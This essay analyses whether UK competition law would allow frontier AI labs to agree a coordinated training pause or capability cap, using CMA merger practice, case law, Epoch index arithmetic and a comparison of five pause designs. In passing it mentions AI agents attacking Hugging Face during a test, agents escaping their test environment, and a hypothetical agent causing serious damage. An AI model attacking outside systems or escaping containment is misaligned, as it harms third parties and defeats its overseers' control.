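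The CMA had evidence of what Giphy had already done in the United States and had reviewed more than 280,000 of Meta's internal documents. It did not have to forecast which advertising service Giphy would have launched in the UK, or how much money it would have made. Under the CMA's guidelines, a rival's efforts can matter even if the rival would probably have failed, provided its success would have cost the other companies a great deal.

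This approach would help the CMA in a case about a pause, because any single training run may fail to produce a clearly better model. Suppose three labs each have an independent 40% chance of producing one from their next run. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so customers would have a 78% chance of getting at least one clearly better model, even though each run would probably fail. If the labs use similar methods, their failures are likely to coincide and the 78% figure would be lower.

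Frontier AI also fits the CMA's description of industries in which dynamic competition matters most. Investment in these industries is slow and expensive and may fail, and companies set the main features of a product while developing it. An AI lab can cut its prices overnight but may need months of training to make a model much more capable.

### The limits of borrowing from merger law

In the Meta case, the CAT reviewed whether the CMA had acted lawfully and had enough evidence for a rational conclusion. It did not decide for itself how much competition Giphy would have provided. In an appeal against a Chapter I decision, such as BGL's, the CAT decides the merits for itself. The same evidence of lost innovation could therefore be enough to uphold a CMA finding in a merger case but not in a pause case.

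The legal tests for mergers and for Chapter I also differ. The CMA may act against a merger that can be expected to lessen competition substantially, so it has to make a prediction in every case. Under Chapter I, it decides whether businesses have broken the law, and it can fine them. Even for mergers, the level of confidence required is open to argument. In Meta, the CAT did not accept "balance of probabilities" as the right description, but the CMA still uses that phrase in its guidelines.

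A merger also permanently ends the rivalry between two companies, whereas the labs would be independent rivals again after six months. They might even invest heavily during the pause, buying chips and preparing data so as to be first when it ended. But the CMA would find it easier to explain how a pause causes harm. In a merger case, it has to infer that the combined company will want to innovate less. Labs that pause have promised not to start the training runs in question, whether or not they want to.

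### Six months of progress in figures

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 estimate was 14 points a year.

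If progress continued at 15 points a year, a six-month pause would reduce it by at most about 7.5 points, a little less than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The loss would probably be smaller, since the labs could keep improving their existing models with better data and methods. It could be larger only if progress would otherwise have sped up, for example because AI systems were doing more of the research.

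Developers outside the agreement would reduce the loss further. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months, equivalent to 5 points. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's score, assuming that outside developers keep improving at the usual rate, the three labs make no progress, and every lab releases its models as soon as it has trained them.

| | Best model if nobody pauses | Best model from the three labs during the pause | Best model from outsiders |
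|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 167 | 167 | 162 |
| After four months | 172 | 167 | 167 |
| After six months | 174.5 | 167 | 169.5 |

After four months the outsiders catch up with the three labs, and the best model available is 5 points worse than it would have been without the pause. The gap then stops growing, because the outsiders now have the best models and keep improving them. On these assumptions, customers never lose more than the 5 points by which the outsiders trailed at the start, however long the three labs stop.

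The CMA would challenge the assumption that developers outside the pause would keep progressing at the same pace. Open-weight developers learn from the leading labs' releases, so they might slow down once those releases stop. They may also lack the chips to overtake the leading labs. Some customers, such as banks, might be reluctant to switch to an unfamiliar developer or to run a model themselves. In merger cases, the CMA considers the related question of whether competition from outside a group of coordinating companies would undermine their coordination.

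If the labs argue that outsiders could soon make up for a pause, they would hurt their case for any exemption they later needed, because such a pause would do little to delay the danger.

The CMA would have to translate the loss of index points into an effect that customers would notice. For example, it might find UK companies that had to delay plans to automate a task because models could not yet do it reliably. If few customers had any use for the extra 5 points, the labs could argue that the loss was not appreciable.

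### Falling prices and lost innovation

The labs might point out that their prices fell during the pause. Prices could easily fall, because three labs that cannot offer better models have to win customers in other ways, and outsiders with nearly equal models would put them under more pressure every month.

A pause can leave customers worse off even if prices fall. Suppose a small firm pays £100 a month for a model worth £130 to it, a gain of £30. During the pause the price falls to £80, so the gain rises to £50. Without the pause, the firm would have paid £100 for a model worth £170 to it, a gain of £70. The pause therefore costs the firm £20 a month.

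The firm would be better off with the pause if the new model were worth only £140, because it would then gain £40 without the pause, compared with £50 with it. A lower price is therefore relevant evidence for the labs, but it is not conclusive. The CMA makes the same distinction between price and innovation in its merger guidelines. Companies may respond to current rivals on price while innovating to protect themselves from future ones, so a loss of dynamic competition can be significant even if price competition is healthy.

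### What the labs would have done without the agreement

The table assumes that all three labs would have kept competing to develop AI without the pause. The CMA could probably prove this if they had already reserved chips and scheduled training runs. The labs' claim that none of them could risk stopping alone would also support the CMA's case.

If one lab would have paused anyway, as Anthropic did in late 2026, the loss would be smaller only if that lab had been ahead, because the other two would have continued and customers could have bought their models. If the labs were level at the start, the best available model would still have reached 174.5 after six months, and the loss would still be 5 points. If the other two had started 2 points behind the cautious lab, they would have reached 172.5, and the loss would be 3 points, the gap between their models and the outsiders' best model.

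An incident that stopped all developers would make a bigger difference. Suppose an AI agent causes serious damage a few days after the labs sign, and the government orders every developer, including the outsiders, to stop large training runs for four months. Customers then lose only the remaining two months to the agreement, or about 2.5 points. If the order lasts six months, they lose nothing to the agreement while it is in force. The labs would still have made an agreement, but the CMA would have trouble showing that it had any appreciable effect.

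The labs could also argue that their pause prevented such an incident. If there was a 10% chance that continuing to race would have led to a 12-month halt, the expected loss from that risk was a tenth of 15 points, or 1.5. If the pause removed the risk completely, the net loss would fall from 5 points to 3.5. The labs could then raise safety without asking a court to put a value on lives, because this argument concerns only the supply of AI models. They would need evidence for the 10% figure, and they would have some. OpenAI stopped part of its own work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is realistic to think that an incident can interrupt progress.

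### Whether safety counts as quality

The labs could again argue that safety is part of a model's quality. The CMA interprets "quality" broadly in its merger guidelines, where its examples include the privacy a digital service offers, the reassurance of a well-known brand and a product's sustainability.

Métropole, a lower EU court's 2001 judgment on French pay television, would make it harder for the labs to argue that a gain in reliability offsets a loss of capability. The court held that an authority weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms when it considers an exemption, not when it decides whether the prohibition applies. If a UK court followed that strictly, the labs would have to prove the gain in reliability themselves under section 9.

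The labs might avoid the problem by arguing that competition had moved from capability to safety and was as strong as before. This argument concerns how much competition there is, so it would be relevant even before any exemption was considered. For example, each lab might move 30 of its 100 research teams from training larger models to making existing ones more reliable, then publish independent test results to win customers from the others. The labs could then fairly say that they were competing hard over something buyers wanted.

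The CMA would reply that the labs were free to compete on reliability before the pause. If customers had wanted more reliability, a lab could have moved those 30 teams on its own and taken business from its rivals. The CMA would also check whether the teams had really moved to safety work or were preparing for the next large training run.

A joint pause could weaken competition over safety. A lab that slows down alone can advertise its caution to customers who worry about safety, and they may accept a less capable model. Once all three labs have paused, none of them stands out as more cautious. The labs could preserve some of this competition by leaving each one free to test for longer, publish more and stay paused after the others resume.

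### What economists have found about competition and innovation

Economists disagree about whether more competition leads to more innovation. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has a weak incentive to invent, because the profits from a new product partly replace profits it already earns.

The same reasoning explains why rivals affect a lab's decision to develop a better model. Suppose a lab earns £10 billion a year from its current model and would earn £14 billion from a better one that costs £6 billion to develop. Looking only at the first year, the lab would not develop it, because the extra £4 billion in revenue is less than the cost. But if a rival is about to release a better model, the lab's earnings will fall to £5 billion unless it keeps up. Developing the better model now increases its revenue by £9 billion,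 so it goes ahead. A pause removes that threat from the other two labs.

Joseph Schumpeter (1942), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, took a more favourable view of large companies with market power. He argued that they can pay for expensive research and that the hope of a temporary monopoly encourages them to try. He also thought that restrictive practices could sometimes protect long-run growth, and compared them to brakes, which let people drive faster than they otherwise would. The labs would still have to show that a pause or cap made later progress faster, for example because companies that had held back from using AI agents began to trust them.

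Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found some truth in both views. They compared the patents of British listed companies with the strength of competition in their industries, measured by profit margins. Innovation was highest when competition was moderately strong, and lower when it was very weak or very intense. They argued that companies level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while companies far behind may give up if competition leaves them too little to gain by catching up. The leading AI labs are nearly level with each other, so on this account competition probably makes them innovate more.

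The pattern may not hold everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American companies. Neither study was about rivals that had agreed not to develop something. The CMA could show without an economic theory that labs which agree not to start large training runs will start fewer of them, but it would need one to explain what the labs did with the time and money they saved, and whether that made up for the loss.

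### The evidence a CMA case team would seek

In merger cases, the CMA looks at internal documents, business forecasts, valuation models and the way companies have responded to a possible new rival. A team investigating a pause would probably ask for:

- training schedules, chip orders and data-centre bookings
- each lab's predictions of how well its next model would perform and how much it would earn
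- board papers on what the lab would do if its rivals refused to pause
- test scores, release dates and prices before, during and after the pause, from outsiders as well as the three labs
- records of customers who delayed a project, switched to an outsider or chose a model because it was safer
- records showing how the labs used their researchers and computers during the pause

The case team would give more weight to a lab's plans from before the pause talks began. The CMA recognises that a company that has decided to merge may stop making detailed plans for operating independently. A lab that expects to join a pause may likewise stop planning its next training run. The case team would also look at whether the lab had the money, the chips and a commercial reason to carry out its earlier plans.

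After the criticism in BGL, the team would also want a statistical comparison. Suppose the three labs and the outsiders were all improving by 1.25 points a month before the pause. During the pause, the three labs improve by 0.25 points a month and the outsiders by 1. The three labs have slowed by 1 point a month and the outsiders by 0.25. If the outsiders slowed because of an industry-wide problem, such as a chip shortage, that also slowed the three labs by 0.25, the pause accounts for the other 0.75 points of the labs' monthly slowdown, or 4.5 points over six months.

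Both sides could dispute that estimate. The CMA might say that the outsiders slowed down because the leading labs had given them nothing new to learn from, so the comparison understates the damage done by the pause. The labs might say that some of their own slowdown would have happened anyway, because they had found faults that each needed to fix. With only three labs and a handful of releases, there would be too little data to settle the disagreement statistically, and the CAT would probably learn more from what each lab had expected its next model to do.

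## Pause and cap designs put through the test

Labs that really wanted to pause would need a more detailed agreement than a promise to stop for six months, and the details could change how a court classified it. The most developed proposal is the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

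1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models, and publish no related research.
4. The pause gives time to study the dangerous capability and put adequate safeguards in place.
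5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Which models must be paused depends on what "similar" means. Suppose one lab's model fails a test of whether it can break into a bank's network unaided. A second lab is training two models of about the same size, one that writes software and one that reads medical scans. If "similar" refers to size, the second lab must stop both. If it refers to the ability that the test measures, the lab can continue training the medical model.

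### What US and EU lawyers have said

Alaga and Schuett set out four ways of running the scheme, and Felstead rates the risk of each under US antitrust law:

- **Voluntary pausing:** Labs promise nothing, though the public may press them to stop. Felstead sees little risk, because a lab that decides alone has not made an agreement.
- **Pausing agreement:** Labs sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures and to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk.
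- **Mutual auditor:** Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor. It promises to pause if its own model fails, and also if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. Felstead thinks this is still risky but easier to defend.
- **Pausing requirement:** The law orders labs to stop. Felstead sees no breach.

The risk in a pausing agreement comes from the US per se rule. Under this rule, courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, without examining the agreements' effects or any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms.

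A UK court that found a restriction by object would also skip the analysis of effects, but would still have to consider a section 9 exemption if the labs claimed one. Felstead cites a US case in which an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Under UK law, the engineers could at least have tried to prove that their ban met the four conditions for exemption.

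Felstead suggests an argument for the auditor version from American college sport. The Supreme Court has declined to apply the per se rule where competitors must agree on something before they can offer their product, as teams must agree on the rules of a game. But a lab can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. The argument would be weak in the UK for the same reason, since the football clubs in Tondela were treated more sympathetically partly because they needed one another to stage a season.

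Voluntary pausing could be riskier in the UK than Felstead's US rating suggests if labs still notify one another of failures. If a lab privately tells two rivals that its next model has failed a test, they also learn that the model will be late. If the rivals then slow down, the CMA could rely on the presumption in T-Mobile that the notice influenced them, and treat the result as a concerted practice. The labs could reduce this risk by publishing the notice, or by describing only the dangerous capability and how to test for it, without naming the model or its release date.

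The signed version would undoubtedly involve joint action. Felstead has pointed out that the terms that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

Felstead also discusses a promise in OpenAI's charter that could lead to something more drastic than a pause. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. In the UK, an agreement to do both would resemble Irish Beef more closely than a pause would, because one competitor would withdraw in favour of another.

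In September 2026, Stijn Huijts of the competition law firm Geradin Partners considered Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" under EU law. According to a summary on PYMNTS, he thinks coordination could breach Article 101, particularly if it restricts innovation or disadvantages new entrants. He distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination designed to limit output or protect established companies. He thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

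A pause does not fall clearly on either side of Huijts's distinction, because it limits innovation to improve safety. His argument more strongly supports a shared standard that lets each lab keep developing its models.

Huijts also finds that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. An incident during a controlled test, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, could therefore fall outside the Act. Labs could argue that they need an agreement because existing law does not deal with the danger, but this gap also means that the Act would not usually require them to stop.

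### Whether a pause restricts output

Felstead treats a coordinated pause as a possible "output restriction", a label that could decide the case under US law. The label fits less exactly if the labs keep selling their current models.

Suppose a lab uses 60,000 chips for training and 40,000 to answer customers' requests. During a pause, it switches 30,000 of the training chips to answering requests. Customers lose the next model, but the lab can now handle 75% more requests, perhaps at a lower price. The beef processors' levy discouraged firms from processing more cattle, whereas this pause encourages the lab to sell more of what it already has.

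The CMA could reply that each new model is a product and a training run is how a lab produces it, so labs that together train three models instead of six have halved their output. But on that view, any agreement not to develop a new product would limit output, even though section 2(2)(b) of the *Competition Act 1998* lists "technical development" and "investment" separately from "production". A pause on training fits the first two terms better.

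A ban on releasing finished models is closer to an ordinary limit on output, because the product exists and the agreement keeps it off the market. Alaga and Schuett's scheme could go further, because it requires labs to stop deploying similar models, and a lab might have to withdraw one that customers already use. The scheme could therefore limit technical development in one lab and current output in another.

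Calling a pause a limit on technical development would not take it out of the object category. The European Commission put such a limit in that category in Car Emissions, and the CMA's environmental guidance treats such limits similarly. The label would still help the labs. Irish Beef, which UK courts must generally follow, would become less directly relevant, so the CMA would have to rely more on Car Emissions, which is only persuasive. The labs could also argue more plausibly, citing Budapest Bank, that authorities have too little experience of such agreements to condemn them without studying their effects.

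### Five designs compared

The table assumes that the three leading labs take part and that each design works as intended. The confidence ratings are judgements about untested law.

| Design | Closest precedent | Likely classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on all large training runs | Irish Beef | Restriction by object | High that the CMA would say so, moderate that the CAT would agree |
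| Standing cap on compute or general capability | Car Emissions | Restriction by object | High for the CMA, moderate for the CAT |
| Pause after a failed danger test, run by an auditor | None close, though Tondela and Meca-Medina help the labs | By effect if narrow, by object if broad | Low |
| Shared safety standard that happens to delay releases | The carmakers' minimum specifications for parts | Not by object, and lawful unless someone proves harmful effects | Fairly high on object, moderate on effects |
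| Pause ordered by UK statute | None needed, because the Act has an express exclusion | Outside the prohibition, as far as the statute requires the pause | High |

### A six-month pause on every large run

The CMA would cite Irish Beef, because the labs would have replaced separate investment decisions with a common one. It would add that the pause stops every large run, whether or not it is dangerous. A lab whose agents keep escaping from their test environment would have to stop, and so would a lab that has solved that problem and wants to train a better translator.

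The labs' best answer is that nobody leaves the market and that authorities have no experience of temporary safety pauses. The CAT might accept this as a reason to study the pause's effects. The CMA probably would not, because the pause is so broad.

The labs could improve the design by changing how they set the size limit. In the original example, each lab promises to train nothing larger than its own current models. If the three labs' largest runs so far used 10, 8 and 5 units of compute, the promise keeps the labs in that order, much as the beef levy protected each processor's usual share.

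If the limit were 10 units for everyone, the second and third labs could catch up, and the first would have to compete with them. This might reduce safety only slightly, since the world already has a model trained with 10 units, though a lab with better methods could train a more dangerous one with the same amount. A common limit would not by itself take the pause out of the object category, but it would remove one of the closest resemblances to Irish Beef.

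### A cap with no end date

A cap on general capability lets the labs that are behind catch up and then stops all of them at the same point. Suppose three labs score 167, 165 and 163 on Epoch's index and agree not to go above 170. If each improves by 15 points a year, they reach the cap after about 2.5, 4 and 5.5 months. Once all three have reached it, none can get ahead by building a more capable model.

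This is the CMA's best argument, because a lab whose model scored 170 would, like the carmakers in Car Emissions, have no reason to spend money on doing better. The labs would answer that they still compete on price, speed and reliability, and that the cap excludes only models too dangerous to build. The second claim would be hard to support because the index combines many different tests, so a model might pass 170 by improving at mathematics without getting any better at hacking.

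Compute caps leave more room for competition because labs can still improve their methods. Suppose that every year, better methods halve the compute needed for a given result. After three years, a lab at the cap could build a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the cap began. The labs would have competed hard over those methods, which helps them argue that the cap does not restrict competition by object. But the cap would have failed to keep capability down, which makes it harder to justify as a safety measure.

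The labs could lower the cap every year to keep up. Each time, they would be negotiating as competitors over how good one another's products could be. A permanent committee to do this would look worse to the CMA than one fixed limit.

A cap on a single dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, would be much less likely to restrict competition by object.

### A pause that a failed test sets off

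In the auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each lab promises to stop if its own model fails and also to stop if a rival's model fails. The second promise causes most of the legal difficulty.

Suppose three labs each test four models a year, every model has a 10% chance of failing, and each failure leads to a two-month pause. If a lab stops only for its own failures, it loses 0.8 months a year on average. If it also stops for its rivals' failures, and all the models count as similar, it loses 2.4 months, provided the pauses do not overlap. Two thirds of that time is due to rivals' failures.

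The CMA would say this stops labs from selling models nobody has shown to be dangerous. It could add that the scheme gives a weaker lab a way to hold up the leader. A lab that is far behind might not mind failing a test, since a two-month delay to its own mediocre model would matter less than the same delay to the leader's excellent one.

The labs would reply that competition continues until there is evidence of danger, and stops only for as long as the danger lasts. Unlike the carmakers, who knew years in advance what their rivals would offer, the labs would not know which of them would have to stop, or when. They could also cite Meca-Medina to show that a court can accept a threshold based on imperfect science, and Tondela to show that unusual circumstances matter. But neither case covers a private pact between product rivals, so confidence here is low.

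A small change would help the labs a great deal. Each lab could test its own models for the same dangerous ability within two weeks of a rival's failure and stop only those that failed, instead of stopping automatically. If the models really are similar, they will probably fail too, so the scheme would lose little safety. The labs have no good safety reason to stop models that pass. With this change, the CMA would more likely have to prove harmful effects.

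The ban on related research also needs limits. Labs have a good reason not to publish instructions that would let anyone reproduce a dangerous ability. But a ban on all research about the failed model could deprive smaller developers of knowledge they need to compete or to make their own models safe. The auditor could approve publications that leave out the dangerous details.

### A safety standard that happens to delay releases

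Under a shared standard, labs might agree to test every new model for a list of serious faults and to fix any they find before release. One lab might need four weeks for this and another eight. Each would still decide for itself what to train, when to start and how far to exceed the standard.

The carmakers' specifications for exhaust parts worked in a similar way, and the Commission's officials saw no reason to investigate them. Labs can also compete to reduce the delay here, because a lab that builds safer models or finds faults faster gets to market sooner. If the standard instead imposed a 90-day wait on every model, even a lab that had fixed everything in a week would have to hold its product back, and the rule would work like a short pause.

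The CMA's best argument would be that the standard is in effect a cap. If the labs knew that no model above a certain capability could pass, they would have agreed on a ceiling, whatever they called it. Labs could answer this by recording why they chose each test and showing that models can pass with enough safety work.

Huijts's analysis suggests that the standard could also disadvantage newcomers. Suppose the tests cost £20 million per model. That is 0.2% of revenue for a lab earning £10 billion, but 40% of the funds of a newcomer that has raised £50 million. The standard could then restrict competition by effect even if every test was sensible. Labs could make compliance cheaper for small developers by sharing their testing software, and could accept results from any competent tester. Network Rail lost partly because it insisted on one approved scheme when others could have done the checks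 to the same standard.

### Which terms matter most

Most real agreements would combine features of several designs. These terms would push a court one way or the other:

| Term | Towards restriction by object | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All large runs, or capability in general | One dangerous ability |
| Duration | Open-ended, or fixed without regard to safety | Ends when models pass |
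| Trigger | A general wish to slow the race | Published evidence of a specific danger |
| Who decides | A committee of the labs | A public body or independent panel |
| Newcomers | Need the leading labs' approval | May stay out, or join on equal terms |
| Information | Schedules and chip orders pass between labs | An auditor reports only whether each lab complied |

Scope and trigger would probably matter most, because a court applying Cartes Bancaires starts with what the parties have committed to do. Duration would matter less. In Irish Beef the Court said that time limits could be relevant only to exemption, if at all, so a committee of labs that froze all training for two months would still risk breaching the prohibition. A careless exchange of training schedules could be unlawful by itself, even if the rest of the agreement was acceptable.

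The labs would also have to decide whether to resume together or separately, which Felstead's description of the scheme's fifth step leaves open. Suppose all three stop after an incident and agree that none may train a larger model until it passes a set of containment tests. The first lab is ready after two months, the second after four and the third after six. If they must resume together, the first lab has to wait four months for the third, so it has less reason to hurry. If each resumes when it passes, the labs compete on safety, and the first to pass gets a head start. Separate resumption would be much easier to defend as a restriction by effect, or as no appreciable restriction.

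Some changes help at the object stage but cause problems later. Letting newcomers stay outside a pause preserves some competition but weakens the safety benefit that the labs would have to prove for an exemption. Publishing the danger threshold lets outsiders check that it is fair, but it also lets labs aim just below it. If the limit on a hacking test is 80%, three labs might all release models that score 79%, and a small error in the test could mean that all three are really over the limit.

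### A pause that Parliament orders

A statutory pause would avoid most of these arguments. Paragraph 5 of the Act's *Schedule 3 General Exclusions* excludes an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition only "to the extent" that the parties made it to comply with a legal requirement. The requirement must come from UK legislation in force or, if it has legal effect in the UK without further legislation, from the EU withdrawal agreement or a related agreement with three other European countries.

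A lab that only obeys a statute does not need this exclusion, because it has not agreed anything with its rivals. The exclusion matters if the law requires labs to agree on something. Suppose Parliament orders all developers to stop training runs above a stated size for three months, and requires them to agree on a common way of measuring size. Their agreement on measurement would be excluded. If they also agreed to stay paused for another three months, that extension could still breach the prohibition, because the exclusion covers an agreement only "to the extent" that it is made to comply with a legal requirement.

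Paragraph 5 also covers only requirements already in force, so an agreement to observe a bill before it becomes law would not qualify. An agreement to comply with a regulator's binding order made under a statute would qualify, but one to follow a minister's letter asking labs to slow down would not.

A foreign law does not qualify for the exclusion for legal requirements merely because it binds the labs at home. The version of *Schedule 3 General Exclusions* (2017) in force before Brexit also covered requirements under the law of another EU member state that had legal effect in the UK, but Parliament has since removed those words. The exclusion never covered American law. If Congress made every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, each lab could comply without making an agreement. A waiver from Congress that only allowed labs to coordinate would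 not protect them in the UK.

In November 2026 the UK government had no legal power to order a pause. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's safety assessment differs from a company's.

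The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would use technical evidence from the institute to decide which risks are acceptable.

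If Parliament created these powers, a binding order to pause would be a legal requirement under paragraph 5, but it might not reach very far. The committee noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. The regulator could probably stop a lab from offering a model to UK customers more easily than it could stop a training run in Texas. If it banned only UK deployment and three labs responded by agreeing to stop training worldwide, the exclusion would not cover their agreement to stop training, because the law did not require it.

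Ministers could also use their existing power to exclude agreements on public policy grounds. An exclusion order would allow labs to pause together without forcing them to. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests conditions that could serve as a starting point, although he wrote them for a US statute on joint research. That statute protects qualifying projects from per se illegality but does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would extend it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if they respond to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. His amendment would only secure a rule-of-reason analysis for such a pause, whereas a UK exclusion order would take the agreement outside the Chapter I prohibition.

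In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit a year later, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute was expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the summit. Labs could use such standards as the published tests in an auditor-run pause or a shared safety standard. The compact would be a promise between governments, and labs could rely on it under paragraph 5 only if UK legislation turned it into a binding requirement.
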